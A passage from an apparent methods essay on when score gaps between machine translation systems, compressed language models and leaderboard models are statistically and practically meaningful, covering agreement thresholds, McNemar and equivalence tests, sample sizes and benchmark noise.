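| CometKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 93% |

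When one system led by one BLEU point, the annotators still preferred the other more than a third of the time. With a one-point lead in CometKiwi, they did so about 7% of the time. Versions of the same metric also differ. A one-point difference corresponds to 66% agreement with the annotators for COMET-20 and 91% for COMET-22, so a researcher who switches to the newer version but keeps the old rule of thumb will misjudge the results. A reference-free version of COMET from 2021 reaches 90% agreement at a difference of only 0.073.

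No fixed factor converts a gap in one metric into a gap in another. A gap of 0.85 points in CometKiwi corresponds to 90% agreement with human evaluators, but no BLEU gap reaches that level. Two metrics can also rank the same pair of systems differently. Kocmi and Zouhar's group picked six pairs of systems from the 2023 WMT contest with a BLEU gap of about one point. In three of the pairs, human evaluators gave the lower rating to the system with the higher BLEU score. In one of those three, the system the evaluators preferred scored 4.3 points higher on CometKiwi.

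The thresholds are less exact than their two decimal places imply. In the unsmoothed data, agreement reached 80% at a gap of about 3.5 BLEU points, compared with 2.34 on the fitted curve. A share of 80% among 300 pairs has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and BLEU's curve is so flat there that this margin covers gaps from roughly 1.8 to 3.2 points. The formula also distorts the results for small gaps. At a gap of zero it gives half of φ₁, so the curve for any metric with a maximum below 100% starts below 50%. The published gap of 0.27 BLEU for 50% agreement is probably due more to the formula than to the annotators' judgments.

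The paper also compared these thresholds with p-values. Kocmi and Zouhar's group used CometKiwi to score three pairs of systems on sampled test sets of increasing size. The average gap hardly changed as sentences were added, while the p-value kept falling, so a threshold on the gap stays equally strict as the test set grows. But the gap varied considerably in samples of fewer than 500 sentences, so a researcher with a small test set still needs the significance test. The paper recommends reporting both.

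### Which pairs of systems the thresholds fit

The table averages over very different comparisons. When one system was an improved version of the other, a two-point gain in BLEU matched the annotators' preference about 90% of the time. For unrelated systems built by different teams, it matched only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* concludes that nobody should use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems.

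That advice is sound, but the 90% may overstate BLEU's accuracy. *To Ship or Not to Ship* explains that Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new models to send to annotators, so the data leave out models that people might have preferred despite a lower BLEU score. In the pairs that remained, the new model nearly always had the higher score. BLEU would then look accurate whenever the new models were generally better, even if it had contributed little to finding them. In the 2021 data, BLEU was the most accurate of twelve metrics on pairs of successive in-house models, at 99.4%, but its accuracy fell to 90.7% when the other model came from another company. COMET was about 98% accurate on both kinds of pairs.

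The thresholds carried over fairly well to other data. On 1,414 pairs of systems from the 2022 and 2023 WMT contests, the metrics overall agreed with people more often when the estimated agreement was higher, although COMET-22 agreed more often than predicted and the 2021 reference-free model much less often. Results were similar for translation into and out of English. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, CometKiwi behaved much as it did for other languages, but chrF did not.

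### What agreement leaves out

Human ratings give these thresholds a basis outside the benchmark, which thresholds taken from published gains lack. The thresholds also let a reader compare results reported on different metrics. But they measure how far to trust the metric's choice of winner, not how much better the winner is.

Suppose annotators give two systems average ratings of 80.0 and 80.2 out of 100. A metric gets the same credit for ranking them correctly as it would if the ratings were 70 and 80. A metric that always agreed with the annotators, however small the gap, would have a threshold of zero. CometKiwi's threshold is low partly because the metric is reliable, so a gap of 0.53 points may correspond to a difference that no user would care about. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* describes its question as how large a gap must be for humans to notice. That overstates the result a little,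 because the annotators rated individual sentences and the preference for one system emerged only from averaging hundreds of ratings.

To set a minimum meaningful difference, researchers would also have to decide how many rating points are worth having. They could then look for the difference in metric scores that reliably predicts a rating difference of that size. They would probably have to do this separately for each language, because the 2021 study found that the scales of several metrics vary by language. Even then, ratings are only a substitute for practical benefits. A translation agency may care most about how long its staff spend correcting the output, and a hospital about rare errors that reverse an instruction. Annotators in the 2021 study could only give such an error a low score, which has little effect on the average when these errors are rare.

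Using a threshold also requires choosing a level of agreement with human judgments. Increasing that level from 80% to 90% raises the COMET-22 threshold from 0.56 to 0.94 points. The right level depends on the consequences of choosing the wrong system. The 2024 paper does not recommend a level, and it warns reviewers not to reject a result because its estimated accuracy is low.

### Newer systems and harder tests

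How well metrics agree with human ratings can change as systems improve. In ToShip23, BLEU agreed with annotators on 73.9% of the pairs evaluated from 2019 to 2021 but on 61.3% of those from 2022 and 2023. CometKiwi's agreement fell from 84.3% to 74.5%. The newer systems may be closer in quality, which would make any metric less accurate without changing the thresholds. But the subject areas and rating procedure also changed, and the paper cannot separate these causes. Almost none of the systems were large language models.

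The 2024 paper also leaves open whether a rise from 20 to 21 BLEU is as reliable as one from 60 to 61. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) offers a way to examine this by dividing the translations from the 2022 WMT contest into 250 groups by human quality score. It calculates a metric's accuracy separately at each level, so that accuracy on poor translations is not assumed to hold for good ones.

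The WMT organisers published rankings based on automatic metrics in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) to help entrants write their papers, and said that human evaluation would replace them. They warned that the metrics may favour systems that use re-ranking, which means generating several translations and keeping the one that scores highest on an automatic measure. Re-ranking can increase a system's lead on a metric without an equal improvement in readers' judgements, and a threshold estimated on systems built without re-ranking would then be too low.

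Changing the test can have a similar effect. The 2024 paper notes that adding unusually difficult sentences can alter the gap between two systems, and WMT has been moving towards harder tests. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on human evaluation of translation, cites the 2025 contest's findings with the subtitle *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. A team using a harder test should check the ToShip23 thresholds against new human ratings before relying on them.

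## Compressed language models and the claim of no loss

Developers who compress a language model want to show that the new version is no worse than the original, whereas search and translation researchers mostly wanted to show that a new system was better. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, usually through quantization, which stores the model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, or through pruning, which removes some of its weights. Developers often publish a score within a fraction of a point of the original's and call the loss "negligible".

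An ordinary significance test is a poor check on a claim of no loss, because the developer hopes to find no difference and a weak test seldom finds one. Suppose that compression has lowered accuracy by two percentage points, and that exactly one of the two models is right on 12% of questions. With 250 questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect the loss only 23% of the time, so the developer can truthfully report no significant loss the other 77% of the time.

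An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. With a two-point margin and the same discordance rate, 250 questions are too few for the compressed model to pass, even if it scores the same as the original.

### Detecting a loss

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a compressed model is any less accurate than the original. The test is an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947). The researcher gives both models the same questions and sorts the results into a two-by-two table. Here is an invented example with 200 questions.

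| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed right | 120 | 5 |
| Compressed wrong | 15 | 60 |

The original model's accuracy is 67.5% and the compressed model's is 62.5%. The test uses only the 20 discordant questions, which exactly one model answered correctly. The original model was correct on 15 of them. If the models are equally accurate, each discordant question is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The probability of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is 0.021, so the loss is significant at the 5% level. With a split of 14 to 6, p would be 0.058 and the loss would not be significant.

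McNemar's original version divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which gives 10²/20 = 5 here. Under a chi-square distribution, the approximate two-sided p-value is 0.025. The exact version avoids the approximation and has more power to detect losses because it tests only for them.

The p-value depends only on the 15 and the 5. If the test had 2,000 questions and the models agreed on 1,980 of them, p would still be 0.021, but the loss would be 0.5 points instead of five. To recover the size of the loss, the researcher needs the discordance rate as well:

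loss = discordance rate × (2q − 1),

where q is the share of discordant questions that the original model got right. In the example, q is 0.75 and the loss is 0.10 × 0.5, or five points.

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to several open models, including versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller Llama answered 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, and the larger one answered 20,282. The group first made four changes that in theory do not affect the model's output, such as running it on different hardware. But between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers still changed from right to wrong or the reverse, because tiny rounding errors accumulate. The test correctly found no significant loss in any of the four cases.

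Storing the attention cache (intermediate results that a model keeps while it writes) in 8 bits lowered the smaller Llama's score by 0.79 points (p < 0.0001) and the larger one's by 0.29 points (p = 0.025). The paper concludes that losses of 0.3% can be "confidently attributed to actual degradations rather than noise".

That claim is too strong for the 0.29-point result. The group combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and counted a loss as significant if any of the three was below 0.05. This rule's false-positive rate can be as high as 15%, although it was lower in the group's simulations. Multiplying the smallest p-value by three, a standard correction, gives 0.075. The result was also one of 17 comparisons in the study. The evidence for the 0.79-point loss is far stronger. That loss remains significant after any such correction, as does a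 0.61-point loss in another version of the larger model.

### Whether a detected loss matters

If the 0.29-point loss is real, the compressed model gives about three more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Whether that matters depends on what the compression saves, which the test does not measure. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a compressed model can be useful despite some loss of accuracy.

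They also criticise Dutta and colleagues' 2024 decision to treat differences of up to 2% as negligible, because the figure is arbitrary. The criticism is fair, but testing against zero does not solve the problem, because a developer who compresses a model has usually accepted some loss in exchange for lower costs. Zero is the right standard for a software change meant to leave the model's accuracy unchanged, since any loss then points to a mistake. One of the group's tests uncovered an apparent bug of this kind. The larger Llama's accuracy fell from 57% to 18% when a popular program ran its 4-bit version, but a spot check with other software found a much smaller drop.

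They also object that a loss in percentage points depends on the choice of questions. They recommend removing questions on which the two models are unlikely to differ, since these take computing time and add no evidence. If a developer removes half the questions for this reason, the loss in points roughly doubles, though the model has not changed and the evidence is about as strong as before. A margin of one point therefore means little unless the developer also says which questions it applies to.

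### Certifying that a loss is small

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, argues that developers who claim equivalence should test for it. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). The first tests the hypothesis that the compressed model is worse by the margin or more, and the second that it is better by the margin or more. The developer may claim equivalence only after rejecting both hypotheses at the 5% level. In practice, the developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks that all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

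Singh's main example compares 4-bit versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B produced by two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ. On 1,000 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, the GPTQ versions averaged 74.28% and the AWQ versions 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. GPTQ alone was right on 9.12% of the problems, and AWQ alone was right on 8.54%. The discordance rate is the sum of these, 17.66%.

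To plan an equivalence test with 80% power, Singh uses the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × discordance rate / margin²,

which gives 2,730 questions for a two-point margin. The 1.645 comes from alpha and the 0.842 from beta, and the formula assumes that the true gap is zero.

A sample of 2,730 questions is too small. When the true gap is zero, the test can fail because the confidence interval extends beyond the margin in either direction. With 2,730 questions, each kind of failure has a probability of 20%, so the test succeeds only 60% of the time. To limit the total failure rate to 20%, each side may contribute only 10%. The standard formula therefore uses beta/2, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the requirement to about 3,780 questions. An appendix to Singh's paper explains why the value for alpha is one-sided but does not address halving beta.

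The correction adds 39% to every sample size in Singh's tables. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the typical requirement at a two-point margin rises from 2,164 questions to about 3,000. The corrected sizes also contradict the paper's statement that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more questions than certifying equivalence. In the GPTQ and AWQ example, detecting such a difference with a two-sided test takes about 3,470 questions, while certifying equivalence takes 3,780.

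| Margin | Singh's formula (60% power) | Corrected formula (80% power) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,210 | 1,680 |
| 2 points | 2,730 | 3,780 |
| 1 point | 10,920 | 15,120 |
| 0.5 points | 43,670 | 60,500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, because the formula squares the margin. A true gap also increases that number. If GPTQ really is 0.58 points better, only 1.42 points remain between the true gap and the two-point margin, and the test needs about 5,400 questions.

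GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, which at this discordance rate would give 80% power for a margin of about 3.4 points. With the 1,000 problems that Singh used, the 90% interval for a single pair of models would extend about 2.2 points on either side of the observed gap, so no result, not even an exact tie, could have passed with a two-point margin.

Testing on more questions would still not settle which method is better, because the result can also depend on the calibration data, the sample of text that both methods use to decide how to round the model's numbers. Singh repeated the comparison with five random samples, giving both methods the same sample each time. GPTQ led by 2.2, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2 points in four runs and trailed by 2.3 in the other. The winner changed with the calibration sample in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

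GPTQ and AWQ are learning algorithms, but the sample-size formula applies to a comparison of two trained models and leaves out the variation between calibration runs. The formula is enough for a developer releasing one particular compressed model, but recommending a method also requires repeating the calibration.

### Changes that cancel out

A compressed model can score close to its original even when many individual answers have changed. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records, for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median rate of changed answers (discordance) was 12.0%, about five times the median accuracy gap of 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

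This matters to anyone who replaces a model in a working product, because customers may notice that answers that used to be right are now wrong, even if the new model corrects an equal number of others. An equivalence test on accuracy does not detect such changes, so Singh recommends reporting the discordance rate alongside the accuracy gap.

The factor of five depends on the size of the test, however, and is not a fixed property of compression. If two equally accurate models had a discordance rate of 12%, chance alone would produce a median observed gap of about 2.3 points on a 100-question test, and the discordance rate would be about five times the gap. On the full MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the median gap would be 0.2 points and the ratio about 60. Many of Singh's 1,707 comparisons use small tests, because 1,311 of them come from MMLU, which the records divide into 57 subjects.

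Small tests also help explain why most comparisons were inconclusive. For older models compressed by volunteers, 4.9% of comparisons passed an equivalence test with a two-point margin and 26.5% showed a significant difference from the original. For newer models from one company, the figures were 17.2% and 6.1%. In both groups, more than two-thirds of comparisons showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

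### Published claims without a margin

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, taken from research papers, descriptions of released models and software documentation. One did not meet the audit's criteria. None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". Six gave a number, but each number was the measured result, not a limit the developer had set beforehand. None of the 16 sources released the individual answers for the tasks its claim covered, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

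Singh does not conclude that the claims are false. Eleven of them could be assessed from the information reported, and ten of those were based on enough questions for a two-point margin. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. None of the sources reported a discordance rate, so Singh estimated the rates from the 1,707 comparisons. At a lower but plausible rate, the GPTQ paper would have needed only 1,364 questions, so Singh left its case undecided. Under the corrected formula, the other ten claims still have enough questions, but the GPTQ paper needs about 1,890 even at that lower rate, so it falls slightly short across the whole range Singh considered.

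How well the claims hold up depends mainly on the margin. Singh set it at two points before the audit and describes this as the margin the field implicitly uses. But developers who call a loss negligible often mean a fraction of a point. If the margin were half a point, seven of the 11 evaluations would have had too few questions, based on the corrected formula and Singh's median discordance rates.

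A margin in points also makes sense only if the scoring stays the same. In a small side experiment, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Two developers using different rules could therefore report a gap many times larger than any sensible margin even if their models were identical.

### Margins chosen with the results in view

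The 5% error rate of an equivalence test holds only if the margin does not depend on the data. A researcher who sees the confidence interval first can always make the test pass by choosing a margin wide enough to contain it.

Singh disclosed a related mistake in an earlier version of the audit. That version treated the largest gap a source reported as the source's own margin, so a developer who measured a loss of 0.15 points was assumed to tolerate no more than that. Under this assumption, four claims rested on too few questions. Singh published that count but withdrew it ten days later, because reporting a measured loss does not commit a developer to treating it as a limit.

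Other papers from 2026 show how loosely researchers choose equivalence margins. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people to rate how closely ten models' answers matched expert answers. Eight of the models scored within 2.9 points of one another on a 100-point scale of deviation. The paper declares all 28 pairs of these models equivalent with a margin of five points, and 24 with a margin of three.

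The paper calls the five-point margin pre-specified, but justifies it by comparing it with the 30- to 48-point gap between these eight models and the two best ones. That gap is a result of the same study, so it cannot have justified a margin set beforehand. The gap was also only 19 points in one of the six subject areas. A five-point difference may well be unimportant, but being smaller than another difference does not make it unimportant.

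The counts are also hard to reconcile with the method. Aledhari and colleagues describe an unpaired test on the average scores for 62 questions. Their published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about two points for the difference between any two of the eight models. With an error that large, no pair could pass at a three-point margin, even if the two averages were identical. A paired test might have produced the reported counts, because the eight models did well and badly on much the same questions.

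Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) used a better-supported margin in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*. They trained a small model to adjust sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer" and compared it with the much larger GPT-4o mini. Eleven listeners rated the results from 1 to 5, and the small model's average was 0.115 points higher (p = 0.095). After finding no significant difference, the researchers ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 points and concluded that the two models were equivalent.

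Stylianou and colleagues defended their margin of 0.25 as stricter than a common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, which would have given 0.44. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, so the test would have failed with a margin of 0.20. They do not say whether they chose 0.25 before seeing the ratings. The main conclusion still holds, because someone deciding whether to use the cheaper model needs to know only that it is not meaningfully worse (non-inferiority), and the interval rules out any loss. Strictly speaking, the data show that the small model is slightly better, by an amount that the group considers unimportant.

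*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses a threshold to show that an effect is large enough to matter, whereas an equivalence test uses one to show that a difference is small enough to ignore. It tested 25 language models that grade other models' output, and measured how much less often their verdicts agreed when the instructions were reworded without a change in meaning than when the same instructions were repeated. It counts a fall in agreement of more than 0.02, or one verdict in 50, as practically meaningful. A lower threshold makes a claim of practical importance easier to support, while a wider margin makes a claim of equivalence easier to support.

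Bellibatlu and colleagues list the rules they fixed before the main experiment, and the 0.02 threshold is not among them. They added several other rules about 70 minutes after recording the first model's full results, which they say do not count as pre-registered. The timing matters little for their largest effect, a fall of 0.181 when models rated the coherence of summaries, which would exceed almost any threshold they might have chosen. It matters more for the only other effect that passed the test, a fall of 0.057 on factual questions.

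### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

Instead of choosing a margin, a researcher can report the smallest one with which the equivalence test would pass. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation. The study used AUROC, another name for AUC, to measure how well a model's reports separate altered runs from unaltered ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and the estimate over 11,216 pairs of runs was 0.5007. Ferrara concluded from this that any effect is smaller than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC.

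The tightest margin is the observed difference, ignoring its sign, plus 1.645 standard errors. This is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. Readers can compare it with the margin their own use requires, and the 5% error rate still holds as long as they do not base that margin on the same data.

The next table applies the same calculation to compressed models, using the losses and standard errors that Kübler and colleagues published, all in percentage points. The p-values are from their test on the pooled questions.

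| Compressed model | Observed loss | p-value for any loss | Tightest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit integers | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit floating point | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.79 | under 0.001 | 1.10 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | under 0.001 | 2.09 |

A user who can tolerate a loss of one point could accept any of the first three models, including the one that Kübler and colleagues' test found significantly worse than its original. The fourth would need a margin slightly above one point, even though its observed loss is smaller. The 4-bit model narrowly fails with Singh's two-point margin, but its weights need only about a quarter of the original's memory. A user with a small computer might gladly accept a loss of two and a half points of accuracy for that saving.

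## Released language models on leaderboards

A company choosing between two commercial language models cannot retrain either, so it cannot run the 2021 test of outperforming, which counts how often one algorithm beats another over repeated training runs. It also has little need for that test, because it will use the released model however another training run might have turned out. The measured gap between two released models can still change with the choice of questions, the answers each model happens to give, and the test conditions. A standard error can account for the first two but usually leaves out the third.

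### What the standard error covers

Miller treats the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from an unlimited population of similar questions. The standard error shows how far the score would typically move if the benchmark had contained a different sample. For independent questions with right-or-wrong answers, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. A score of 84% has a standard error of 2.9 points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and 0.5 points on a benchmark with 5,000 questions.

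The choice of questions matters only to someone who wants to generalise beyond them. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, so a learner needs to know only those answers. A company that has collected the exact tasks it wants a model to do is in the same position. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, concludes that nobody needs a hypothesis test in this case, because the gap on those questions is a fixed quantity. That is true only if each model always gives the same answer to each question, and language models usually do not.

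If a model answers every question K times, the variance of its average score is

(variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n.

In one of Miller's examples, the variance from differences between questions is 1/12 and the variance from randomness in the model's answers is 1/6, so asking each question six times instead of once and averaging the scores removes five-ninths of the total. Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always give its more likely answer, so it would always be right on a question it used to get right 70% of the time and always wrong on one it used to get right 30% of the time. In Miller's example the total variance stays at 1/4, and the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating questions.

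Agents, which work through a task in many steps, score differently from run to run even at temperature zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands). They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The range of ten runs is about three times their standard deviation, so two runs would typically differ by less. But if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, in line with many of the group's measurements, single runs of two equally good agents will differ by more than two points about a third of the time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the group's power analysis, in which detecting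 a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Even that many runs would establish the gain only for those 500 tasks.

Two released models usually answer the same questions, so a tester can analyse the difference between their scores on each question, which is called a paired analysis. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's guide, leading models' scores on individual questions have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. If two models' scores are equally variable, correlations in this range mean that pairing reduces the number of questions needed by 30 to 70%. Kotawala found a median reduction of slightly more than half across 40 pairs of open models, but wrongly presents it as an improvement on Miller's sample-size formula, which already assumes a paired analysis.

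Miller uses two invented models to show that raw scores can mislead. Dreadnought leads Galleon by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, which has the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. A buyer who counts benchmark wins would choose Dreadnought, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. A buyer who needs a gain of at least one point could act on that result, but one who needs two points could not yet be sure.

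Miller's sample-size formula requires the user to specify a difference worth detecting, but the guide does not explain how to choose it. The three-point difference in its worked example is only an illustration.

Leaderboards often show score gaps that their benchmarks are too small to measure well. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power, which requires a z-score of 2.80 instead of 1.96. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were unresolved. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the similarity of questions within a subject. *PolyRoute* (2026) reports that its 322-question benchmark can resolve only gaps of about 3.6 points or more among the top five systems, which are at most 2.8 points apart.

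A list of ten models also contains 45 pairs, so about two pairs would differ significantly by chance even if all ten models were equal. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to such lists and corrects for the number of comparisons.

A buyer can sometimes choose between two models even when it is unclear whether the gap in their scores is statistically significant. Kotawala examined a gap of 0.46 points between two open models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so the gap is significant at the 0.05 level under only the first. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.23 points, which puts a one-point gap 2.3 standard errors above the observed one. A buyer who would switch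 only for a gain of at least one point can therefore decide not to switch, whichever version of the test is used.

### One model with six sets of resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes an experiment in which the same model received different scores. When the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out from the command line, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing environment, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

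Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but stopped any task that exceeded it, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that might have succeeded. The system behind the official leaderboard let tasks exceed the recommended amount briefly.

Anthropic then ran one Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold at six resource settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit.

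| Change in resources | Failures caused by the environment | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | fell from 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001) | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
| 3x to no limit | fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | rose by almost 4 points |
| 1x to no limit | fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above 3x, they let the model use more demanding methods, such as installing large software packages. One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing a standard set of data-science tools, and under a strict limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others program the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The resource setting can therefore affect which model wins as well as the models' scores.

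The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic also tested models on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and raised the memory to as much as five times the baseline. The score rose by 1.54 points, but Anthropic gives no p-value for the increase. If repeated attempts at one problem have an average variance of 0.1, the standard error of the increase is about 0.9 points. The increase could therefore be due to chance, although the score rose each time memory was increased.

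The 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench is much stronger evidence. The test correctly rejected the hypothesis that resources made no difference, but both scores came from the same model. If two companies had published them for two different models, readers could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference in ability.

### Where the three points come from

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three percentage points until the testers have documented and matched their settings. It chose this threshold because scores varied by just under two points across the moderate range of resource settings, and simple confidence intervals span one to two points. Adding the two figures is reasonable in principle, because asking more questions does not average out a difference in hardware.

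Both numbers are doubtful, however. The two-point spread appears to come from the settings between 1x and 3x, where Anthropic found no significant change. Some of it is probably the same sampling noise that the confidence intervals measure, in which case the advice counts that noise twice. The intervals are also too narrow for many benchmarks. If two models each solve about 80% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task, their scores must differ by 3.5 points to be significantly different by Wang's rule of thumb for the variance, even on identical hardware.

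Test conditions can change a score by more than three points. The score varied by six points across the full range of resource settings. The research group Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A threshold large enough to allow for unknown scaffolds would rule out most gaps near the top of a leaderboard. It is better to test the models under matched conditions, in which case Anthropic's advice no longer applies.

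The three-point threshold, like the search thresholds that depend on the number of topics, helps identify weak evidence but does not measure usefulness.

### Broken tasks

Testing models under identical conditions does not help if the benchmark marks correct work as wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of flawed tests and signs that models had seen the tasks in training (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

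An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The true share could be higher because these reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

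Some broken tasks reject correct solutions, for example because the tests require details missing from the instructions. Others have such weak tests that incomplete solutions pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would earn only 70 points from them. The best published score is 80.3%, so at least 10 points must come from broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were weak or because the model guessed or remembered what they required.

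A three-point gap on this benchmark amounts to 22 tasks, while about 220 tasks are broken, so the broken tasks could account for the whole gap. They could also hide part of a real difference. If two models get the same result on every broken task, a three-point gap on the sound tasks shrinks to 2.1 points overall. The standard error doesn't account for either problem, because it estimates how the score would vary over similar questions with similar faults. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then check whether a model keeps its lead without the broken tasks.

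### Three checks on a lead

A model can also lead because a few subjects happen to suit it. Oh (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases by comparing every pair of the top 20 models (14 for time series) on each of ten public leaderboards. In each pair, the model with the better average had to pass three checks.

- Effect size: the average difference across tasks, divided by the standard deviation of those differences, had to be above 0.2.
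- Win rate: the model had to do better on more than 60% of tasks.
- Breakdown point: reversing the ranking had to require removing more than 20% of the tasks, even if the tasks that favoured the leader most went first.

| Leaderboard | What it ranks | Pairs failing at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | language models | 39% |
| LiveBench | language models | 44% |
| Open VLM | vision-language models | 42% |
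| Open ASR | speech recognition | 46% |
| VBench | video generation | 54% |
| TabArena, three boards | predictions from tables | 58 to 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, two boards | time-series forecasting | 62% and 75% |

Oh concludes that more than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. The pooled figure, 52%, depends on the mix of leaderboards. The ten leaderboards come from seven benchmarks, and the two benchmarks counted more than once have the highest failure rates. Weighting each benchmark equally gives 50%. On the two language-model leaderboards, most pairs passed all three checks, although on MMLU failures were more common among the top ten models, where claims of leadership matter most.

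The value of 0.2 for effect size is a convention from behavioural research, where the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling standardised differences of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The standard deviation there usually describes how much people differ from one another, whereas in Oh's check it describes how much the gap between two models varies from task to task. At 0.2 the gap is a fifth of this variation, although Oh writes that the gap "only slightly exceeds" the variation.

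These checks, like a win rate across training runs, do not measure the size of a gain in points. A model that gains 0.1 points on every task, give or take 0.02, has a standardised effect of 5 and passes all three.

The three properties overlap, although Oh treats them as independent. If the differences across tasks follow a normal distribution, a win rate of 60% corresponds to a standardised effect of 0.25, and a breakdown point of 20% to one of 0.35. Any pair that passes the third check will then pass the other two. The third check had the highest failure rate on eight of the ten boards, so the main result depends mostly on the 20% limit. That limit comes from robust statistics, where it describes how well an estimate withstands bad data. On MMLU, a leader fails if it would lose the lead without its 11 most favourable subjects out of 57, which is a demanding standard when scores are close.

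Oh defends the 60% win rate as lenient because Bouthillier and colleagues recommended 75%. But the 75% is a share of training runs, while Oh's 60% is a share of tasks on which one fixed model beats another. If a model is truly worse on 40% of subjects, repeating the test will not change that. In Oh's example, someone picks a chemistry tutor by its average MMLU score and gets a model that is weak in chemistry. That person needs the chemistry score, which a win rate across 57 subjects cannot replace. Oh accepts that an average is often good enough for choosing a model, and objects mainly to calling the top model "state of the art" on that evidence alone.

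### The smallest gain that would justify switching

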